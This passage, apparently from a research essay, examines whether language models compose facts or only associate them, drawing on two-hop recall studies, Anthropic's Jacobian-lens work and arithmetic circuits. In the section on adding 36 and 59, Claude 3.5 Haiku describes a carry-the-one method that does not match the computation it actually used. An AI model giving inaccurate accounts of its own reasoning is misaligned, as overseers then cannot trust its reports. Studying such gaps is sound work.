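Balesni and colleagues then tested whether layer order caused the failures. If training places facts in layers at random, about half of the pairs should be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50 per cent if layer order is the only problem. They also trained Llama's layers selectively, so that the lower layers learned the first facts and the higher layers learned the second, but its performance on the combined questions stayed close to chance. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

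The outcome changed when only one of the two facts was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language. The model had already learned from ordinary training text that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, it correctly answered more than 99 per cent of questions about the invented facts, about 65 per cent of questions about the real facts, and roughly 20 per cent of questions that combined the two.

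The model had learned only about 65 per cent of the real facts, so its overall score of 20 per cent means that it combined perhaps three in ten of the pairs it had learned. Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning because no shortcut could raise the score above chance. That may be slightly too strong, since one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was born in Finland, and her Finnish surname could make correct answers about that country more likely. But her name has no apparent link to Scala, so such hints are unlikely to explain the whole result.

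The failure with two invented facts suggests that a model can know a fact without being able to use it in the middle of a computation. Balesni and colleagues propose that the bridge entity, here Hay, plays two roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training shapes an internal state suited to producing the word "Hay" as output. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to look up the city from the word "Hay" as input. The combined question requires the output of the first step to serve as the input of the second, but teaching the model the facts separately does not train it to make the two forms match.

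This doesn't explain why a single real fact is enough to help, and the researchers leave that question open. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. The small transformers they trained from scratch failed to combine two facts whenever the second fact had never served as a second hop in training. Ordinary text may have given Llama practice in getting from a description of Scala to facts about the language, but nothing in the experiment gave it practice in getting from a description of Hay to Hay's birthplace.

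Models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as composition, but they suggest that the first item then directly predicts the answer. If so, the model has learned a shortcut, and it may do the same with real facts that often appear on the same page.

### Compositional and direct processing in one model

Both routes can operate in a single model. The Dallas graph includes a direct path and one through Texas, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar mixture across a wider range of tasks. They gave models ten examples of a task, each with only an input and its answer, followed by a new input. The 18 tasks included translating a word's opposite into Spanish, finding the birth year of a film's director, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

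The researchers focused on Llama 3 3B and on cases where it could do each step separately. At each layer, they used the model's final matrix to rank every token and recorded the rank of the intermediate result. When the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", the Spanish for "authentic", the English word "authentic" appeared clearly in the middle layers. When the model went from a film to its director's birth year, the researchers found no sign of the director, even when it answered correctly.

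Most individual cases showed either little trace of the intermediate result or a strong one. The researchers scored the trace from 0 to 1, and 82 per cent of cases scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Whether a task left a strong trace was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on it.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked for something that would predict which route the model takes. Every token has an input vector, called its embedding, and an output vector, which the model uses to score that token as the next one. For some tasks, adding roughly the same vector to each input's embedding gives a result close to the output vector of its answer, as if every answer lay about 100 kilometres north-east of its input on a map. A model needs only one step for such a task and doesn't have to compute an intermediate result.

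The trace of the intermediate result was weaker in tasks that a single move fitted better. This fit explained 65 per cent of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the average over several models was similar. This suggests that a model works out the intermediate result when it has no simple, direct representation of the combined relation.

The comparison for Llama 3 3B includes only 12 tasks, because the model rarely succeeded at the other six, and three of the 12 are translations of opposites into different languages. The fit may also be good simply because birth years are similar to one another. A single move could lead from any film title to the region of birth years, but the model would still need some way to choose the right year.

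Few texts mention a film together with its director's birth year, so it is also unclear what a direct link from one to the other would be based on. The model might represent the director in a form that the researchers' method missed. They found similar results with a version of Patchscopes and with an intervention, which makes this less likely, but they acknowledge that current methods can read only some of what a model represents.

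### Scores in 2026

More recent models combine facts from memory better than the SOCRATES scores on questions involving years would suggest, but they still lose accuracy quickly as chains grow longer. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion weights, with their written reasoning turned off. One set of questions used chains of two to six real facts from the database Wikidata, and included a chain only if the model could answer each question in it separately.

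They compared a model's performance when it had to recall the facts with its performance when the facts were in the prompt. In the prompt, they gave every person, place and thing an invented name, so that memory could not help. They also added 16 other chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its beginning. For models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, the results were as follows:

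| Number of hops | Facts recalled from memory | Facts in the prompt, with invented names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | not stated as a range | at least 94% |
| 4 or more | 12% or less | falling to between 4% and 29% at six hops |

The scores for two hops from memory may include some answers reached through shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two items that are not neighbours in the chain, but a text could still mention non-neighbouring items from a remaining chain together. One of their examples asks when the director of *Jaws* was born, and an article about the film could contain the answer. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from SOCRATES.

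Memory cannot explain the results with invented names. These models can combine two or three stated facts (two or three "hops") almost perfectly without writing out intermediate steps, although even the best of the three fell from 99 per cent at three hops to 58 per cent at five. When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could draw on both the text and their memory, they answered 36 to 71 per cent of six-hop questions correctly, compared with 2 to 6 per cent from memory alone.

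Even when the prompt contains every fact needed, success depends on the form of the problem. In another test, the researchers described a random network of 50 to 60 points by listing which pairs were connected. The same three model families could almost always name a point's direct neighbour, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. A typical point has about eight or nine others at that distance, so a random guess would be right roughly one time in six. This task is harder than following a chain because each point has several neighbours and the model must exclude those only one step away.

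*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes failures on an even simpler task. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, said which of them each of three other people shared a birth year with, and asked when someone in the second group was born. Models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3 per cent accuracy expected from guessing. Changing the wording or the network's design did not help.

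Model size alone probably does not explain the contrast, because Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B combined invented facts in its prompt more accurately than chance. The cause may be more training or different training text. Either way, learning to predict text does not by itself give a transformer the ability to combine two stated facts.

### When each hop is itself a recalled link

Suppose Llama does get from Nadia to Scala and from Scala to Odersky. It learned the first link in fine-tuning and the second in ordinary training. A critic can say that this is still only two associations in a row, just as activation can pass from "lion" to "stripes" through "tiger" without anyone drawing a conclusion.

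Recalled facts can be the premises of an inference. A person who works out who created Nadia's favourite language also has to recall both facts. The dispute is about what combines them. The experiment with Nadia shows that the model did not remember the combined answer, but it leaves open whether the model has a general way of combining facts or whether the first link happens to end where the second begins.

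If a model has a general way of combining two facts, it should usually succeed whenever it knows both of them, and each failure needs a special explanation. If it merely follows links, it should succeed only when the first link leaves the bridge entity in a form that triggers the second, so it may fail even when it knows both facts.

The results from memory fit the second explanation better. Models succeeded with countries but mostly failed with years, and they failed to combine two invented facts that they could recall perfectly. A general mechanism could still exist but often receive its input in the wrong form. Back-patching gives this idea some support, since the right answer sometimes appeared when an intermediate state passed through the earlier layers again. But if the mechanism works only on inputs that training has prepared for it, it may be hard to distinguish in practice from a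 collection of links.

The results with invented names in the prompt are harder to explain by stored links, because a model cannot have learned in training what follows from a name the researchers made up. To answer correctly, it has to match the name at the end of one stated fact with the same name at the start of another and ignore 16 similar chains. This is close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require of an inference, which is that the same item appear in both premises, whatever that item is.

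An associationist could answer that the prompt creates temporary links between the names and that activity then follows those links. That may fairly describe what attention does, but it stretches "association" to include following a chain of stated facts to its conclusion, which many people would call a simple inference. The chains also used familiar relations, such as "director" and "father", so the test shows flexibility with names more than with relations.

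Khandelwal and Pavlick also point out that the number of hops in a question need not match the number of steps the model takes. They suggest that a model treats a relation as a single unit if training has given it a good representation of that relation, and composes only when it lacks one. For example, it could treat "the mother of Ann's husband" as the single relation "mother-in-law". If a model answers a familiar question without an intermediate step, that is therefore weak evidence that it cannot compose.

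## Whether one intermediate result serves many questions

Someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can use that fact to work out the state's capital, its governor or the country it borders. A language model could give the same answers without using that fact, if training had linked "Dallas" to each answer separately. The Dallas swaps cannot show which of these happens, because the answer to every prompt was a capital.

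### A common cause for many answers

The philosopher Gareth Evans described a similar difference in 1981, when discussing what speakers know about their language. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences such as "John is bald". One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, so Evans proposed distinguishing them by the causes of their understanding. A single state explains why the second speaker understands all ten sentences that contain "John", while the first speaker's understanding of each sentence has a separate explanation.

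Martin Davies developed the idea later in the 1980s. By this criterion, a system uses a piece of knowledge, rather than merely behaving as if it did, when one internal state is the common cause of all the answers that depend on that knowledge. The two speakers would differ when what they knew changed. If the second forgot the word "John", she would lose ten sentences, and if she learned that it named somebody else, she would reinterpret all ten. The first could lose or revise one of those sentences without changing the other nine.

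Fodor and Pylyshyn used the term systematicity for a related pattern, in which anyone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey. They argued that these abilities go together because the two thoughts have the same parts. A common cause is one explanation for this pattern of abilities, but the speaker who memorised a hundred sentences shows it too, only because her list happens to be complete. Systematic answers are therefore evidence of a shared state, but not proof, and gaps are evidence against one. The models that combined facts through countries but mostly failed with years had such a gap.

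### Counting the links

An illustration with invented numbers shows what a shared state would save. Suppose a model has to answer 5 questions about the state that contains each of 10,000 cities. With a direct link from every city to every answer, it needs

10,000 × 5 = 50,000 links.

If it goes from the city to one of 50 states, and then from the state to the answer, it needs

10,000 + (50 × 5) = 10,250 links.

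A sixth question would add 10,000 links to the direct arrangement and 50 to the shared one. Going through the state saves links only when there is more than one question. For capitals alone, the direct arrangement needs 10,000 links and the shared one needs 10,050.

Sharing links leaves more of a model's limited capacity for other things, although real networks do not store links as countable items, and training rewards accurate predictions rather than efficient storage. However, sharing works only if the two steps happen in the right order within a fixed number of layers. A model might use shared links for most cities and keep direct links for a few that appear in text very often, such as Dallas.

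### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports some of the most direct tests of whether one internal state serves many questions. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and built a tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), to find the model's representation of a concept. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

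The method has four steps:

1. Take the residual stream at layer l and position t, and consider a very small change to it.
2. Calculate how the final-layer vector would change at that position and at each later position t′. For a small enough change the effect is linear, so a matrix can describe it. This matrix is the Jacobian, ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t).
3. Average the matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text: Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all t′ ≥ t.
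4. Multiply the result by M, the model's final matrix for scoring tokens. Each row of MJₗ is the J-lens vector for one token at layer l.

The researchers read an internal state h by calculating softmax(M · norm(Jₗh)), where norm is the model's usual rescaling of the last vector and softmax turns scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words.

The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in a single prompt. Strengthening "spider" might make the model more likely to say "8" on a prompt about legs and "web" on a prompt about gardens. If it also makes the model more likely to say "spider" across prompts, that shared effect will remain after averaging. Nanda adds that the change is too small to trigger further computation, so the lens detects what the state already contains, not what the model would later derive from it.

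An older method, the logit lens, leaves out Jₗ and applies the final matrix directly to an earlier layer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gave "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", replaced it. This order fits a two-step computation, but the comparison only read the model's layers and did not change them.

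There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so a mixture of them could describe any state. In practice, only about 25 contribute more than random directions would. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of states formed by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. A state's J-space component is the point in that set nearest to it. This component accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and it has recognisable content only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers.

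### Silent problems with several steps

To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers measured how much of each J-lens vector the state contained and exchanged the two amounts. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would end up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions would stay the same. This change is gentler than the Dallas swaps, which used negative values and amplified the replacements.

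Gurnee and colleagues made such swaps on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The model's top answer matched the replacement in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because the replacements were random, this is better evidence than five hand-picked swaps. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model may represent a concept in a way that no single token captures.

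Nanda considers whether association could explain these results. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might activate a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, a direction for capital cities. Their sum would be close to "Paris", without the model going from champagne to France and then from France to Paris. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well at the same layers. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely because, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer.

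When he repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, he confirmed the core claims, but on some prompts the two swaps worked about equally well. "Frenchness" may therefore explain some answers. Even where the timing rules out that explanation, the model could still get from France to Paris through a learned link, since a link would also put the country before its capital.

The researchers then asked how much of a concept's influence depends on its J-space component. For each bridge entity, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They subtracted the average for all the bridge entities, which left a direction for that one alone. Its J-space component typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. On 90 two-hop prompts, they obtained these results:

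| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component only | 61% |
| Everything except the J-space component | 28% |
| Everything except the J-space component, while holding the concept's J-space activity at its original level | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder affects the answer mostly by changing J-space in later layers. So a small part of the model's activity carries most of the intermediate result's influence on these questions.

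In longer calculations, several results appear in order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7". At first, 21, 42 and 49 all rose together in the J-lens rankings, but 21 reached the top about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 last. A model that remembered the answer would not need 21 or 42. The early overlap suggests that the steps are less separate than they are on paper, although further interventions confirmed that each number mattered at about the depth where the lens detected it.

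### One country and several questions

A test closer to Evans's criterion kept the content fixed and varied the question. The researchers gave the model prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each. The answers became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Anthropic argues that a single edit could not have changed all four answers if each had relied on its own stored version of "France", so the answers must draw on one shared representation.

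The larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 (40 per cent) made the matching answer the model's first choice. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101 (53 per cent). Hugging Face takes this as meaningful evidence that the model reuses a concept, but not as evidence that the concept fully controls the answer. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space, so the model may handle small numbers elsewhere or represent them in a form that the lens misses.

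A weakness in Anthropic's argument from separate copies is that a J-lens vector is an average over many contexts. The vector for "France" could be a blend of several representations, one used for capitals and another for currencies, and a swap along that vector would alter each of them a little. Researchers could check this by splitting the vector into parts and testing whether the part that changes the capital also changes the currency.

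The word "France" also appeared in the prompts, so the model did not have to work it out. Another experiment avoids this limitation. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model eight passages without naming the language they were in, and set several tasks that depended on it. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the question:

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
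|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, answers to questions like the first four changed to match the swap on almost every trial, but the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The language's name appeared in J-space about equally often in all the tasks, so the lens could not have shown which tasks used it.

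These results only partly meet the common-cause criterion. One state, which the model had to derive from the text, lies behind its answers about the language's name, author, greeting and currency. But the model uses some other route to write in Spanish and to notice a French sentence, which also depend on the passage being Spanish. This second route does not show that the first is unreal, since a person can also speak grammatically without consulting the rules they would give if asked. It does mean that we cannot say without qualification that the model has a single piece of knowledge about the language.

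A test with line lengths showed a similar split. To continue a passage with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters are in a line. When the model was only continuing the passage, no numbers appeared in J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the model never wrote a number, but numbers appeared in J-space even more often, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across 11 passages. The model can evidently bring information it already uses for a routine task into J-space when a question requires it.

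### Removing J-space

If many abilities depend on a shared set of representations, removing that set should damage those abilities together. To test this, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks while removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They kept any vectors that matched the ten tokens the unmodified model was most likely to produce next, because removing those could block the answer itself.

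On the 50 two-hop prompts, accuracy fell from close to perfect to close to zero under the heaviest removal. The other tasks divided as follows:

- **Little change:** general-knowledge questions with multiple-choice answers, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
- **A fall to well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in its undamaged state:** decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating, and writing sonnets.

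The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps store intermediate results that J-space would otherwise have to hold.

They describe the abilities that survived as automatic and those that declined as flexible. The results only partly fit this description. Trivia questions often need a single remembered fact, yet scores on them fell, while scores on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge did not. This may be because multiple-choice questions supply the answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Completing an analogy and finding the odd one out seem to require similar comparisons, but only scores on analogies fell. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will need J-space.

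Removing ten vectors at every position is also imprecise, because it removes whatever is active, including content unrelated to the question. Evans's criterion requires a narrower test, in which researchers remove one concept, such as "France", and check whether all the answers that depend on it fail while others are unaffected.

### Outside assessments and tests

Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, cognitive neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the work. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that can all read from a shared workspace, which admits only a limited amount of information at a time. Dehaene and Naccache think the use of one representation in many later computations fits this idea of global availability. They also note that J-space seems to hold more than human working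 memory, about 25 active concepts compared with three or four items. Later tests reduced the difference, because many of the 25 turned out to be facets of a few ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in J-space at a time.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, researchers at Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities, accept that some representations are unusually available for reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a unified system. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the J-lens picks out directions with large effects on the output, so one should expect those directions to be influential. Anthropic's researchers found that the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random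 directions, but this may partly reflect how they chose the vectors.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes the point more exact. Any matrix transmits some directions more strongly than others. If the averaged Jacobian turns direction vᵢ into direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ, then the J-lens vector for token q is

j = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ · w) vᵢ,

where w is the row for q in the final matrix. A direction therefore counts for more in the mixture if the network transmits it strongly and if its effect resembles the output for that token. This selects for influence, but it does not guarantee that a swap from "France" to "China" will produce the right capital and the right currency. Butlin and colleagues agree that nobody could have predicted these effects from the definition alone.

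Their doubt about a unified system also matters less for Evans's criterion than for the comparison with the brain. The criterion requires one state for "France" to cause the answers about France, whether or not the model uses the same mechanism for "France" and "21".

Tests on open models have had mixed results. Besides Nanda's replication on Qwen, a LessWrong post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports a negative result. On one measure of how well each method recovered the correct answer, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its lens was built from 30 text sequences at first and 150 later, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. The small sample may not explain the result, since Nanda got useful results from ten short prompts. GPT-2 is far smaller than the models in the other studies, so it may have little J-space to find. The test also examined only what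 the lens can read, not reasoning.

*J-CoT* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B-Base to carry intermediate results from one step to the next in J-space. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, programming and logic problems was 53.9 per cent. It fell to 50.9 per cent when a newly learned internal format replaced J-space, and to 49.5 per cent when the model could not read the stored results. J-space therefore seems to be a convenient format for such results. Because the researchers trained the model to use it this way, the experiment provides little evidence about what models do without that training.

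### Whether an associative network would have the same hub

An associationist can accept nearly all of this. In a network that works by spreading activation, "France" is one node with links to Paris, the franc and Europe. Every answer about France depends on that node, so the network meets the common-cause criterion. Sharing a node also saves as many links in an associative network as in any other, so the link count doesn't favor inference either. The criterion can separate a shared state from separately stored answers, but it isn't enough by itself to tell inference from association.

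Some of what J-space contains looks associative too. After the model had read only the word "shark" at the start of a list, J-space already held "whale", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Following a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic also tested arbitrary pairings, such as sequences that began with "violin" and always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space made the model worse at supplying the last word when other words separated the pair, but not when the two were adjacent. Remembering that "river" goes with "violin" requires only association, so a step can pass through J-space without being an inference.

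Defenders of the reasoning view can reply that a node in an associative network passes activity to everything linked to it, whereas the model uses the same content in different operations depending on the question. The language experiment supports this reply, because "French" led to an author, a greeting or a currency, depending on which was asked for. However, the simple addition that reproduced the Dallas result can also produce this pattern, since "French" and the request for an author would both add support for Victor Hugo.

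Addition fails when the same content has to push the answer in opposite directions. One of the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues could provide such a case. The model saw a series of choices between A and B and learned that the last one had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat that choice or switch. Before it answered, J-space contained words such as "repeat" or "switch", and exchanging them reversed the choice. The right answer depends on two things:

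| Strategy | Last choice was A | Last choice was B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | A | B |
| Switch | B | A |

Suppose each strategy and each last choice adds a fixed amount to A's lead over B: r for "repeat", s for "switch", a for a last choice of A and b for a last choice of B. The two cells that contain A require r + a > 0 and s + b > 0, so r + s + a + b must be positive. The two cells that contain B require r + b < 0 and s + a < 0, so the same sum must be negative. Therefore, no set of fixed amounts can produce all four cells.

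A model would therefore have to do more than add up links to fill in the whole table correctly. The published prompts cover only one column, because A was the last choice in all of them, and a fixed link from "switch" to "B" would be enough to get that column right. Running the same swaps with B as the last choice would test the rest of the table.

A study of avoidance also partly supports the idea that one intermediate result serves many questions. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, and was told to name either that country or a different one. The concept should promote the word "France" under the first instruction and help to suppress it under the second. Dehaene and Naccache report that when Gurnee's team removed the concept from the earlier layers of J-space, the model could still name the country, but it failed to avoid the name about five times as often.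 The same content seems to have different effects under different instructions. Associationists allow for inhibitory links, so they could explain the avoidance by a link that the instruction activates.

They could also treat each combination, such as "switch after A", as a unit with its own link to an answer. That works for four combinations, but the number of units is the number of contents multiplied by the number of operations, and a shared state was attractive because it needs fewer. Whether the reply succeeds, and how far, then depends on whether the operations are general enough to accept new contents.

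Gurnee and colleagues point out that the J-lens also does not show how the model relates the items it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Butlin and colleagues suggest that a better map of the model's representations might have separate entries for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Without such entries, researchers can tell that "France" is available to many operations, but not whether the model represents it as the country the question is about or as one the text merely mentions.

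## General rules or many stored cases

Stored links between specific combinations cannot explain how a model handles combinations that were not in its training data. Whether the model reasons or only associates therefore depends partly on whether its internal steps work for any content of the right kind or only for particular content.

### Steps that depend on content

The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls a step content-specific if it depends on the particular content. The step from Texas to Austin is content-specific if it relies on a link between the representations of those two places, because that link can't be used for California. A non-content-specific step applies the same computation whatever the content is. Millière's example is a learning program that stores memories of past situations and compares each new situation with all of them, using the same measure of similarity whatever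 each memory is about.

Millière thinks that in neural networks the difference between general rules and stored cases is a matter of degree. For example, a mechanism might find the capital of any US state but work poorly for Canadian provinces. The Dallas swaps are compatible with a mechanism like this, since they needed stronger injections for British Columbia than for Georgia.

### Copying a pattern and binding a role

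The best-known general mechanism in transformers is the induction head, which continues a pattern by copying what followed the same item last time. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorvan Pell, and later the name "Zorvan" appears again. Two attention heads work together to predict "Pell":

1. At the first "Pell", a head in an early layer looks one position back and records in the residual stream that the previous token was "Zorvan".
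2. At the second "Zorvan", a head in a later layer searches for a position with that record. It finds "Pell" and copies it forward as the likely next token.

Training cannot have linked Zorvan to Pell, because nobody had used the name before. Beckmann and Queloz explain that the mechanism works equally well for "Marie Curie" and for random sequences of tokens. Researchers first identified it in a small two-layer model, and the evidence that large models rely on it comes mainly from their behaviour.

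An induction head shows that a transformer can learn a step that works for any content. When a token reappears in a text, the head copies whatever followed it earlier, whether or not that makes sense. Few people would call this an inference, so generality alone doesn't make a step reasoning.

Reasoning also needs a way to keep track of which item plays which role, as the question about Ann's landlord's employer showed. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a mechanism for this in 2024. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of "binding ID" vectors that attention heads use to link entities to their attributes. These vectors are like numbered tags. If a prompt says that Ann lives in Rome and Bo lives in Oslo, Ann and Rome carry one tag while Bo and Oslo carry another. To answer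 a question about Bo, the model looks for the place with Bo's tag. The tags would work for any names and places, so they are more plausible than induction heads as part of an inference.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a useful test because people can write down the general rule exactly, and because a model could also get many sums right from memory. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". To find out what the features respond to, they measured each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. The attribution graph has two paths that run in parallel:

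- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for numbers that end in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That feature activates another for sums that end in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

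When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

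Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, gives a similar example with decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, although it could give flawless instructions for comparing decimals. Zhang concludes that language models can state rules they cannot reliably carry out, and suspects that the arithmetic circuits researchers find are elaborate pattern matching. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku example, by contrast, the model's answer was correct and only its account of the method was wrong.

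The last-digit path looks like a set of stored cases, since each of its central features covers one pair of digits. Many people also memorise the sums of single digits. The path is more general than a set of stored cases because the model uses it in a range of contexts.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements. An observation began at minute 6 and similar ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. In a list of academic references, the feature helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

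A model can also use the result of an addition without stating it. For the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as an answer. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, so the features for 4 + 5 also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result, and the model answers 27. A stored case can therefore be part of quite flexible computations. Lindsey and colleagues say they don't yet know how the model recognises, across such varied material, that it should add and which numbers to add.

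### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether models use a general algorithm for arithmetic or memorise the answers, and concluded that they do neither. The researchers tested four open models, with 6 to 70 billion weights, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Both numbers in each problem, and the answer, were single tokens, which in Llama 3 8B means whole numbers up to 1,000.

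The researchers first replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic problem, and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produced the answer. By the researchers' measure, these heads and MLPs accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. Within the MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to do the arithmetic.

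Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded to only one of the two numbers in the problem and passed information to later layers. The researchers call these patterns heuristics. They wrote a program to match neurons to them, and it matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

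Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. The table uses their neuron for the range from 150 to 180 and two heuristics invented for illustration. Each adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits it.

| Heuristic | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number ending in 6 minus number ending in 8, so result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
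| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three heuristics, though no single one is enough to determine the answer. The real model works the same way but with many more neurons, each of which contributes a little.

This is different from a table of remembered sums. There are 501,501 ordered pairs of whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000, or about 157 for each of the 3,200 neurons, which is too many to store one per neuron. Combinations of neurons could store more, but neurons that cover whole ranges would be a strange way to store separate sums.

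*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a more unified mechanism, in which a model places numbers on a helix. A number's height on the helix gives its size, and its positions around several circles give its remainders. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions to find the position of the sum, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The two accounts may describe the same thing at different levels. For example, a neuron that reads the helix at one point on a circle of period ten would respond to every tenth number and look like a heuristic for last digits. If so, it could be fair to describe the model as using either many narrow heuristics or one geometric method, and the number of separate rules that researchers count depends partly on whether they look at single neurons or at the whole representation.

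### How errors could distinguish heuristics from a rule

If a set of heuristics gives the right answer for every sum up to 1,000, it gives the same answers in that range as the schoolbook rule for addition. The two can still differ in how they fail, what happens when researchers damage them, and whether they work beyond the range on which the model trained.

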